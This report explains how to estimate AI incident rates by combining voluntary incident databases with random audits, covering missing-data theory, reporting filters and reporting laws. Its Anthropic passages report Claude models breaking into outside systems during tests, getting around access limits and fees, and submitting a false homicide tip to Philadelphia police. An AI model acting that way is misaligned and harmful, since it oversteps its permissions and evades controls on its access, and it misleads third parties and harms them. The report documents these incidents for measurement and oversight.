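# Estimating AI Incident Rates from Voluntary Reports and Random Audits

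## Incident rates and missing reports

An AI incident database is a public collection of reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced archive that draws largely on news coverage, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. These databases help engineers and regulators learn how AI systems fail, but they cannot be used on their own to estimate how often, because they include only events that somebody noticed and made public and do not list the systems that ran without trouble.

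Random audits might supply what voluntary reports lack. In a random audit, an examiner selects AI systems by chance, with known probabilities, and checks each one whether or not anyone has reported anything about it. Statisticians in other fields already combine selective records with random samples, but doing so for AI incidents is still a proposal. The question is whether this combination would reveal the true incident rate, and how selective the reporting was, without researchers first having to explain why incidents go unreported.

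### Incidents, units and rates

The word "incident" has no settled meaning. OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves it for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights, and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to such harm. In aviation, a cockpit fire that burns a crew member is an accident, while one that someone puts out in time is an incident. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* starts from the aviation usage but adopts an adaptive criterion, under which editors accept or reject submissions by a growing set of rules. This works for an archive but is awkward for estimating a rate, because a rule change can alter the count even if the number of actual events stays the same. A rate needs a definition fixed before counting begins. For this purpose, an incident is an event in which an AI system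 caused or nearly caused harm, which is broader than the OECD's definition.

Including near-harm can change an incident count considerably. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools. In 184 of them, a real party suffered a real consequence. Of the other 303, 280 were researchers' demonstrations or security flaws disclosed to vendors. An analyst who counts only harm starts from 184, but one who also counts near-harm has to decide whether a working attack that nobody used was a near miss, and could end up anywhere between 184 and 487.

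A rate also needs a denominator. The *unit* is the thing that can have an incident, for example one deployment (an AI system in use at one organisation) over one year, or a single run of an agent. The *frame* is the list of all units. The *incident rate* is the share of units that had an incident in a stated period. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) suggest writing all of this as one question before working with any data: how many events of which kind occurred per period, among which subjects, exposed in which way?

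The choice of unit can change an incident rate by several orders of magnitude. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) treats healthcare as the hardest case, because the stakes are highest there and because AI affects care at several levels at once, so no single denominator captures them all. At the finest level, one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of model outputs, most of them unseen in the background. Suppose a hypothetical diagnostic system used at 50 hospitals produces 20 million outputs in a year, and clinicians respond to its advice in 400,000 decisions. It is involved in 40 incidents, each traceable to one output and one decision, at 20 of the hospitals. The incident rate can correctly be reported as 2 per million outputs, 1 per 10,000 decisions, or 40% of deployments. The vendor would presumably quote the first figure, and a hospital deciding whether to buy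 might care more about the last, although a rate per deployment gives a clinic with thirty patients the same weight as a teaching hospital.

Real figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Few of these signs may be incidents, but the user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, and that gap would carry over to any incident rate built on such data.

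### What a rising count can mean

If reported harms double in a year, Santoro points out, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or twice as many systems may be in use. He considers self-driving cars the one area that largely avoids this problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. But companies do not have to tell NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting them for fleet size or mileage, and warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has more cars driving many more miles.

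Mengesha and colleagues studied a case where the count and the rate seem to move in opposite directions. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users had sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. The team then used surveys, web traffic and company statements to estimate harm and exposure separately. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all support-seeking conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%.

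The 60% figure is unreliable because it comes from OpenAI's results on deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The direction of change is more believable than the figure itself, though the team's own simulation gave only 58.6% weight to "more use, less harm per use" and 31.6% to the conclusion that the data could not settle the question. The entries are also a poor measure of harm. Three of the twelve from 2025 were composite stories rather than single cases, and two of those three account for the jump in assessed harms from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. One of the two was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a review of harmful chatbot personas.

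*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes two opposite reporting biases in the AI Incident Database. When public attention to AI grows, the press covers more incidents, so the count rises along with usage even if nothing else has changed. As AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and coverage declines. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate attention from risk by including Google search trends in its model, along with proxies for exposure and a correction for late reports. The search data help to the extent that searches track whatever makes people report incidents, which is itself an assumption about reporting.

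Even with good exposure data, report counts would be hard to interpret. US colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported on campus each year, and *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) analyses those numbers for 1,973 institutions. Reports grew by nearly half between 2014 and 2018, while the student population stayed close to 10.6 million, so more exposure cannot explain the rise. Either assaults became more common or more students came forward, and a college would want to respond differently in each case. Some schools with as many as 36,000 students recorded no assaults in a year, and these zeros are just as hard to interpret.

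### 120 reports from 10,000 deployments

In a simple example, a register lists 10,000 AI deployments, all in use for a full year. A voluntary scheme receives 120 confirmed incident reports, each from a different deployment. For simplicity, no deployment has more than one incident and every confirmed report is true.

Perhaps 120 deployments had an incident and all 120 operators reported it. The incident rate is then 1.2%. Or perhaps 600 deployments had an incident and each operator had a one-in-five chance of reporting, which makes the rate 6%. The database contains 120 entries either way, and nothing in the entries need differ. What the database does fix is a product:

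incident rate × reporting probability = 120 / 10,000 = 0.012

where the *reporting probability* is the chance that an incident, once it has happened, leads to a report. A rate of 1.2% with a probability of 1 satisfies the equation. So does 6% with one fifth, or 12% with one tenth, and with no further assumption the rate could lie anywhere from 1.2% to 100%. A larger register would not help. With a million deployments and 12,000 reports, the analyst would know the product more precisely and the two factors no better than before.

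Statisticians say that the reports do not *identify* the rate. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives the usual definition for statistical models, which is that a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the data. If each deployment behaves independently, the number of reports follows the same binomial distribution whether the incident rate is 1.2% and every incident is reported or the rate is 6% and one in five is reported, so the rate is not identifiable. More generally, a quantity is identified when the distribution of the observable data, together with stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Under the assumption that operators report every incident, the rate is identified as 1.2%, but that figure is wrong if the assumption is false.

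Bradshaw and Blei describe the same problem for counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of rare events in a period. Reports then depend only on the true event rate multiplied by the reporting probability. Placing a vague Bayesian prior on each factor does not solve the problem. They cite an earlier proof by Moreno and Girón that, with a flat prior on the reporting probability and a standard uninformative prior on the event rate, the expected number of true events is infinite. Bradshaw and Blei instead used outside information from a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they went to the police. The other remedy they name is validation data free of underreporting, which a random audit would try to produce.

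Duplicate reports make it possible to separate how often problems occur from how readily people report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied calls to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. They prove that an analyst who discards duplicate calls cannot separate the two using such data. Once the first call establishes that a tree is down, the number of further calls before an inspector arrives shows how fast people report it. Using this method, they found that residents reported problems three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

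AI incident databases contain many duplicate reports. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, or more than four reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. But the method requires reports of an incident to arrive independently and at a steady rate, as they roughly do when strangers walk past the same tree and report it. One news story about a chatbot failure often prompts others. If only the company that suffered a failure knows about it, no outsider can report it, so its reporting rate may be zero, a case the model excludes. Kumar and colleagues, who merged 115 duplicates while building their registry, state that duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found, because their sources overlap and were never a random sample.

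### Three kinds of missing data

Unreported incidents are a case of missing data. Every deployment has a true value, 1 if it had an incident and 0 if it did not, but the registry records that value for only some deployments. A scheme that collects only incident reports is an extreme case because every recorded value is a 1. The 9,880 deployments that sent no report include both deployments without incidents and deployments with unreported ones. A *null return*, a report stating that a deployment had no incident, helps separate these two groups. Suppose the scheme also invited null returns and received 2,880. Together with the 120 incident reports, that makes 3,000 returns.

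How an analyst can use 3,000 returns out of 10,000 depends on why the other 7,000 are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification of missing data in 1976.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** Whether a value is missing has nothing to do with any characteristic of the unit. A server fault that wipes a random tenth of the returns is an example.
- **Missing at random (MAR).** Whether a value is missing does not depend on that value once the observed variables are taken into account. Hospitals might file more returns than shops because they have compliance staff. If hospitals with an incident file as often as hospitals without one, and likewise for shops, the data are MAR given the sector.
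- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** Whether a value is missing still depends on unobserved values after that adjustment. An operator that would have sent a null return in a quiet year has an incident, fears a lawsuit, and sends nothing.

The term "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers, because the data may be missing very unevenly as long as observed features account for the unevenness. When they do, the correction is easy. Suppose 2,000 of the deployments are in hospitals and 8,000 are in shops. Hospitals sent 1,000 returns, 80 of which reported an incident, and shops sent 2,000, of which 40 did. Pooling the returns gives 120 incidents in 3,000, or 4%, which is too high under MAR because hospitals are over-represented. The separate rates are 8% for hospitals and 2% for shops. Applied to the full register, these rates imply 160 incidents in each sector, for a total of 320 and an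 overall rate of 3.2%.

Now suppose that silent deployments had incidents at twice the rate of those that filed, or 16% in silent hospitals and 4% in silent shops. That adds 160 incidents among the 1,000 silent hospital deployments and 240 among the 6,000 silent shops. With the 120 reported incidents, the total is 520 and the rate is 5.2%. Under the first account, a hospital files with probability one half whether or not it had an incident. Under the second, it files with probability one third after an incident and about 52% otherwise. Both accounts fit the same 3,000 returns and differ only in what they imply about deployments that sent nothing, so no calculation on the returns can favour either one.

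Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any missing-not-at-random (MNAR) model, there is a missing-at-random (MAR) model that fits the observed data equally well. They split the fitted MNAR model into a part that describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and a part that describes the missing values given the observed ones. The data provide no information about the second part. Replacing it with what MAR would imply leaves the first part unchanged, so the new model fits exactly as well but predicts different missing values. A good fit is therefore not evidence for MAR. Any test of MAR against MNAR assumes a particular family of models, and that assumption has to be justified by something other than the data.

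*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) shows that MAR is untestable if only one variable has missing values. If two or more do, the data can refute MAR but never verify it. A registry could run such a test if its form had two questions that operators sometimes skip. Under MAR, among operators in one sector who answered the incident question, those who answered yes should skip the second question no more often than those who answered no. A higher skip rate would refute MAR, but passing the test would not show whether operators with incidents skip the incident question itself. The paper also describes a survey in which the very rich and the very poor conceal their income. If income is the only variable, even infinitely many responses would not be enough to recover its true distribution.

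### Notation, data fusion and the question

Five symbols keep the later arguments short. They follow Wang, Ghassami and Shpitser (2023), in *Identification and Estimation for Nonignorable Missing Data*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | features known for every unit | sector, model version, number of users |
| M | a correlate of incidents | number of complaints in the operator's support log |
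| Y | the incident indicator | 1 if the deployment had an incident, 0 if not |
| R | the indicator that a value is observed | 1 if the registry holds the value, 0 if it is missing |
| G | the dataset | 1 for voluntary reports, 2 for audits |

The incident rate is the probability that Y = 1. In the example above, where X is the sector, MAR means that R is independent of Y given X.

*Data fusion* means combining two datasets to recover a quantity that at least one of them cannot give alone. Wang and colleagues applied it to hospital admissions in New York in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when records often failed to show whether a patient had been admitted. They added data from March 2023, when record-keeping had improved and the gaps were of a simpler kind. The second dataset contains M but not Y. Neither dataset alone identifies the average of Y, but the two together can if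 certain assumptions hold about how they are related and what causes the gaps in the first. An audit of AI deployments could resemble the second dataset if the auditors see only complaint logs, or it could be more informative if they record the incidents themselves.

Knowing the incident rate and the reporting probability doesn't explain why incidents go unreported. Suppose an audit established that 600 of the 10,000 deployments had an incident. The incident rate is then 6%, and with 120 reports the reporting probability is one fifth. The operators behind the other 480 incidents may never have noticed them, or may have noticed every one and kept quiet on legal advice. The reporting probability is the chance of noticing an incident times the chance of reporting it once noticed, so one fifth could be 1/5 × 1, 1 × 1/5, or 2/5 × 1/2. As with the incident rate and the reporting probability earlier,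 the product alone doesn't determine its factors. This matters for policy because better monitoring would help operators notice incidents but wouldn't make them report the ones they already notice.

The incident rate and the reporting probability do not reveal why incidents go unreported. Whether an analyst can learn both without knowing those reasons depends on what the auditors record. If they record Y, the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about why people stay silent, but the audit must be random, complete and accurate. If they record only M, the analyst again needs an assumption about what drives reporting, and its credibility depends on what is known about why operators, users and journalists stay silent.

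## Why AI incidents go unreported

An AI incident enters a public database only after someone notices it, connects it to an AI system, records it and tells someone else. Any of these steps can fail. An analyst who has reports but no audited incidents has to make an assumption about these failures, and the most convenient one is that values are missing at random (MAR) after adjusting for features such as sector and country.

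### How entries reach the databases

The AI Incident Database largely reflects what a small group of people happen to read. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of those submissions, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, an average of about 40 each, and anonymous contributors sent the rest. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters send a single report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, have sent hundreds. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some set up keyword alerts. The submissions are mainly news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which to accept.

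The OECD's monitor instead uses software to take clusters of articles from a news-tracking platform, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated material. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Part of its greater size comes from double counting. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit reported a month after an accident may become a second incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the monitor's records for actual harm and merged them with the AI Incident Database and a third archive, AIAAIC. The merged set had 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the monitor alone.

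Companies contribute very little to either database. The AI Incident Database invites developers and operators to respond publicly to entries about their systems, but Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the invitations began. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The press or somebody else had already made these incidents public, but the companies reported only 33 of them (1.7%) in their filings.

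### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a database. The table lists what mainly drives each filter and whether a database could record it.

| Filter | What drives it | Could a database record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | who is in a position to see the harm, and how hard anyone looks | Partly. Operators could state what they monitor and how many logs they search. |
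| Attribution to AI | whether the people affected know that an AI system was involved | Partly. Operators could state whether they tell people, but not what a victim suspected. |
| Recording | logging practice, and fear of creating evidence | Logging practice, yes. Fear, no. |
| Disclosure | severity, legal exposure, publicity | Sector, country and company size, yes. Severity, only for incidents that somebody reports. |
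| Capture | press coverage, language, contributors' habits | Largely, from the database's own submission records. |
| Scope | the definition and the editors' judgement | Yes, if editors keep a log of what they reject. |

Small differences at each filter multiply. If one kind of incident passes each of the first five filters with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.4, about 33% of the first kind get through, compared with about 1% of the second. A twofold difference at each filter therefore becomes a 32-fold difference before any editor applies a definition.

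The number of incidents a company finds depends heavily on how hard it looks, even when it has complete logs. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for the outside evaluator METR, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else of similar or greater severity.

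Harm is hardest to attribute to an AI system when the people affected cannot see the system. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people from certain postcodes. Rejected applicants see only the lender's decision. No individual has the money to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the pattern. By contrast, a customer insulted by a chatbot knows where the insult came from and can post a screenshot.

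Legal risk affects whether a record exists. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, tries to explain why companies have not joined it in sharing incidents. A claim for damages requires a harm, and an incident report is a written account of a harm that opposing lawyers may be able to obtain in a lawsuit. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the most reason not to write it down. McGregor notes that many of them do collect complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". An auditor might find these correlates of incidents (M in the notation above) even where no incident file exists.

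The last two filters are in the databases themselves. The OECD monitor's entry on the Anthropic break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), lists three affected organisations and is dated 1 September, eight days before Anthropic published the fourth case. Another OECD entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), covers laboratory simulations that caused no real-world harm, according to its summary, so an analyst counting harms would have to remove it. Other events are too spread out for editors at the AI Incident Database to count easily. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The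 scandal could count as one incident or as one per family, and nobody knows exactly when the algorithm's part in it began.

### Twelve entries and four million conversations

A database count can be far lower than an estimate of harm. The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues compares 12 matching database entries for 2025 with an estimate of about 4 million harmful conversations.

Of the 12 database entries, six describe individuals who died by suicide, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers drew harmful answers out of a chatbot, so no vulnerable user was involved. The other three are the composite stories mentioned earlier. The OECD monitor gave 77 matches for the same year, and three individual cases remained after the team removed composite stories and duplicates.

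The 4 million is the product of several rough figures. The team started with OpenAI's published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users and scaled them up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots. They took 18% as the US share, which gave about 243 million weekly US users of all chatbots by December 2025. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied by the share of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

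Nearly every step of the estimate is open to doubt. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once, in October 2025, for its own users, and the team applied it to every chatbot for two years. Someone in distress for ten weeks is counted ten times. The share of undesired answers matters most, and it comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests. If 8% had been the right share for ordinary conversations all year, the 12 million support-seeking conversations would have produced about 1 million harmful ones. That is below the team's range of 2 to 8 million, which allows for error by a factor of two in either direction.

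Dividing 12 by 4 million gives three in a million, but this is not a reporting probability, because the numerator counts database entries and the denominator counts conversations, most of which probably led to no injury. A real reporting probability would require the number of people whom a chatbot's answers helped to harm, which nobody has. A bad answer in a private conversation is normally seen by one person, who may not recognise it as a failure. Mengesha and colleagues judge that such conversations have little chance of entering a database unless physical harm follows, so severity is a major factor in which cases are recorded.

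### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web access. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have.

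More details of one case became public because the police spoke about it. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, made up a sighting and submitted it as a tip. Anthropic found the submission in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on Wednesday 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

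Those dates separate two stages at which an incident can go unreported. Detection took 72 days, and telling the police took another nine. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a penalty for slow reporting could have shortened the second. The police had a record of the tip the whole time, marked as spam, but had no reason to look at it and no way of knowing that an AI system had written it. Only the developer's logs could connect the tip to the AI system. If Anthropic had not kept and searched those logs, this incident would almost certainly have stayed unknown.

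### Does reporting satisfy missing at random?

If a database accepts only incidents, its data cannot be missing at random (MAR), because every recorded value is a 1 (an incident). MAR could in principle hold for a scheme that also accepts null returns, which are reports that no incident occurred.

Legal exposure can bias an incident rate estimated from voluntary reports even when no operator withholds a return because of an incident. Suppose there are 1,000 hospital deployments in one country, half giving treatment advice and half scheduling appointments. The treatment systems have incidents at a rate of 20%, but only 30% of their operators file a return, whether or not there was an incident, because hospital lawyers dislike paperwork about treatment. The scheduling systems have incidents at a rate of 4%, and 70% of their operators file. The true overall rate is 12%. The scheme receives 150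 returns for treatment systems, 30 of them reporting an incident, and 350 for scheduling systems, 14 of them reporting one, so its estimate is 44 incidents in 500 returns, or 8.8%. Adjusting for sector and country doesn't change this estimate, because all the deployments share both.

The analyst can correct this version of the problem if the register lists what each system is for. Reweighting the two groups, as with the hospitals and shops earlier, then recovers 12%. A registry could collect much of this kind of information, such as a system's purpose, its number of users, whether it can affect someone's health or income, and whether its operator is a listed company.

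This remedy does not work for severity, because severity does not exist until an incident has happened. A registry can record that a system could injure someone, but not how badly it injured someone at a deployment that did not report. The same is true of the publicity an incident attracts and the lawsuit a particular victim might bring. These consequences of the incident also influence the decision to report, so R still depends on Y however many features of the deployment the analyst adjusts for, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

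The best evidence on this point comes from comparing different harms within the same company. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether a company's SEC filings had mentioned a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred. Alphabet's filings had done so for 66% of its system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for none of its harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The figures were 61% and 4% at Meta, and 60% and 0% at Microsoft. Because each comparison is within one company, sector, country, size and legal department cannot explain the gap. This evidence is indirect because mentioning a type of risk to investors is much easier than reporting an incident, and the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors. Still, companies that are selective about which risks they name are probably also selective about which incidents they report.

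The direction of the resulting bias is also unclear, so an analyst who knows only that reporting is selective cannot tell whether to adjust the rate up or down. Journalists are more likely to report severe incidents than mild ones, but a company facing a lawsuit over a severe incident may be less likely to report it. In a scheme with null returns, the estimated rate will be too high if most returns come from deployments whose problems have already been in the news, and too low if the missing returns are mainly from operators who fear litigation.

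Some null returns will also be filed in good faith and still be wrong. Suppose Anthropic had filed a return at the end of August for its July tests on random webpages. It would have stated that it knew of no false police tip. The dataset would have recorded 0 when the true value was 1, and no method for missing data would have corrected the error, because the value was not missing. Even if a scheme persuaded every operator to file, it would miss any incidents that operators had failed to detect and so understate the incident rate.

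### Reporting duties in December 2026

Some laws require AI incidents to be reported, but the duties in force are narrow. The EU AI Act contains two. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as employment and credit. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). As of December 2026, Article 73 therefore appears to have little practical effect, which leaves Article 55 as the EU duty that matters. Mengesha and colleagues add that the definition of a serious incident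 excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is also in force. It applies to a few developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Examples include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or bodily injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU and California do not require publication either, so even full compliance might add nothing to a public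 database.

It is not clear that the Philadelphia tip or most of the self-harm conversations would meet the thresholds in the two state laws. The laws do not cover hospitals, banks and shops that only use an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI-specific reporting duties anywhere as of May 2026, although there are sector rules such as NHTSA's for self-driving cars. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a much wider range of incident terms and open a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over its terms and thresholds.

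Where a reporting duty applies, it changes which incidents go unreported. Large developers become more likely to report severe incidents to an authority, but reporting mild ones remains optional, so the gap in reporting between the two may widen. The number of reports will jump when a duty begins, whether or not the systems have changed. The operator is usually the first to judge whether an event meets the reporting threshold, and fines or lawsuits give it a reason to decide that the event does not. A duty to report known incidents can also discourage operators from looking for them. Anthropic learned of the January break-in and the Philadelphia tip by reviewing its own logs, and a developer that never did so would not have known about either incident.

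## Random audits that record the incidents themselves

Suppose the reporting window for the 10,000 deployments has closed with 120 confirmed reports. Auditors then pick 500 of the deployments at random and examine each one closely enough to tell whether it had an incident. They find incidents at 30 of them. Six of these incidents were already in the database, and the other 24 are new.

These numbers are enough to estimate both the incident rate and the reporting probability. Of the 500 audited deployments, 494 had sent no report, and 24 of those 494 (about 4.9%) had an incident. The register contains 9,880 deployments that sent no report, so the same share implies 480 unreported incidents:

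total incidents = 120 + 9,880 × 24/494 = 120 + 480 = 600

The estimated incident rate is 6%, and the estimated reporting probability is 120/600, or 20%. The calculation uses no information about why the other 480 incidents went unreported.

### Where the reporting mechanism drops out

Write Yᵢ = 1 if deployment i had an incident and Rᵢ = 1 if the database holds its value. Every incident is either in the database or missing from it, so

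Σ Yᵢ = Σ RᵢYᵢ + Σ (1 − Rᵢ)Yᵢ

*Data integration by combining big data and survey sample data* (Kim and Tam, 2020) starts from this equation to combine large self-selected datasets with small surveys. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds whatever pattern the reports follow. The reported part, Σ RᵢYᵢ, is 120. The unreported part is the number of unreported deployments times their incident rate, which the database lacks. An auditor measures that rate, whereas an analyst who assumes that values are missing at random (MAR) uses the rate among deployments in the same sector that filed reports.

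To see that the measurement is sound, let Aᵢ = 1 if the lottery picks deployment i. Each deployment has the same known chance π of selection, here 500/10,000 or 1/20. Count each unreported incident that the auditors find as 1/π = 20 incidents. Averaged over every way the lottery could have turned out, the result is

E[Σ Aᵢ(1 − Rᵢ)Yᵢ/π] = Σ π(1 − Rᵢ)Yᵢ/π = Σ (1 − Rᵢ)Yᵢ

which is the true number of unreported incidents. Only Aᵢ is random here, and the auditors control it. Rᵢ and Yᵢ already have their values when the lottery takes place. Operators could have hidden every severe incident and reported every trivial one, and the average would still be right, because the formula contains the probability of being audited and never the probability of reporting. The rate is therefore identified even when the reports are missing not at random (MNAR).

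The multiplier in the worked example was 9,880/494, which equals 20 because the lottery happened to pick exactly one in twenty of the reported deployments. If it had picked ten of them instead of six, 490 audited deployments would have represented the 9,880, and the multiplier would have been 20.2. Kim and Tam recommend calculating the multiplier this way whenever the size of the register is known.

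*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same estimate is a form of standardization, the reweighting used earlier for hospitals and shops. The two groups are now "reported" and "not reported". The reported group makes up 1.2% of the register and has an incident rate of 100%. The other group makes up 98.8% and has a rate of 4.9%, so the weighted average is 6%. Because the groups are defined by reporting itself, the estimate doesn't need the assumption, made for hospitals and shops, that sector explains who filed.

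### What the reports add to the audit

The audit can identify the incident rate without the reports. Thirty incidents in 500 audited deployments gives an estimate of 6%. Adding the reports makes that estimate more precise, but not by much in this example.

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the truth over repeated lotteries. It is about 104 incidents for the audit alone and 93 for the audit and reports together, which narrows the 95% interval from 397–803 to 417–783.

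The gain is small because only six of the auditors' 30 incidents were included in the 120 reports, which leaves 24 as a source of uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, a count of k rare events typically varies by about √k, and each incident in the audit represents 20 in the register. The estimate from the audit alone therefore varies by about √30 × 20 ≈ 110 incidents, and adding the reports reduces this to about √24 × 20 ≈ 98. The exact figures are slightly lower, partly because the audit covers a twentieth of the register and about equally because √k slightly overstates the variation when incidents are as common as 5% or 6%.

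Now suppose operators had reported 480 of the 600 incidents. An audit of 500 would find, on average, 24 reported incidents and six unreported ones, and the standard error would be about 47. For rare incidents, adding the reports cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a fraction close to the reporting probability, so reports improve precision least where underreporting is worst.

Kim and Tam give the general formula. The variance with both sources, divided by the variance of the audit alone, is about

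(1 − W) × S²ᵤ / S²

where W is the share of units in the reports, S² is the variance of the outcome across all units and S²ᵤ is its variance among the units outside the reports. In the example this comes to 0.988 × 0.0462/0.0564, or 0.81. Almost all of the reduction comes from the second factor, since the reports cover 1.2% of the deployments but 20% of the incidents.

Without any reports, the auditors would need to examine about 610 deployments to match the precision of 500 audits plus 120 reports, and about 2,000 to match that of 500 audits plus 480 reports. Reports that already exist cost little to use, so saving even 110 audits could justify the work of matching them. For a scheme that has to pay for returns, Kim and Tam derive a break-even price per return of (n/N)/(1 − W) times the cost of an audit, where n is the number of audits and N the size of the register. This assumes that the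 outcome varies about as much among units that did not file as it does overall. With 500 audits and the 3,000 returns from the earlier example, the break-even price is about 7% of the cost of an audit.

The reports are useful for more than improving precision. Estimating the reporting probability requires both sources, and in this example its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 29%. The reports also describe 114 incidents that the auditors never saw. If a failure affected only five deployments, a random audit of 500 would have a 77% chance of missing all five, but a single operator's report would reveal it.

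### Auditing only the deployments that did not report

If confirmed reports are always true, auditing a deployment that has already reported an incident wastes the audit. In *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026) propose drawing the random sample only from units that did not volunteer data. The volunteers form a *certainty stratum*, a group that enters the estimate in full with a weight of one. The estimated total is the sum over the volunteers plus the sample average multiplied by the number of other units. As before, the estimate uses no model of who volunteers.

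They tested this on a simulated population of 10,000 in which about 70% of units volunteered a value, and units with higher values were more likely to do so. They sampled about 40% of the rest and repeated the process 100,000 times. On average, two standard corrections that assume MAR overestimated the total by about 4.6%, while the certainty-stratum estimates were off by less than 0.01%.

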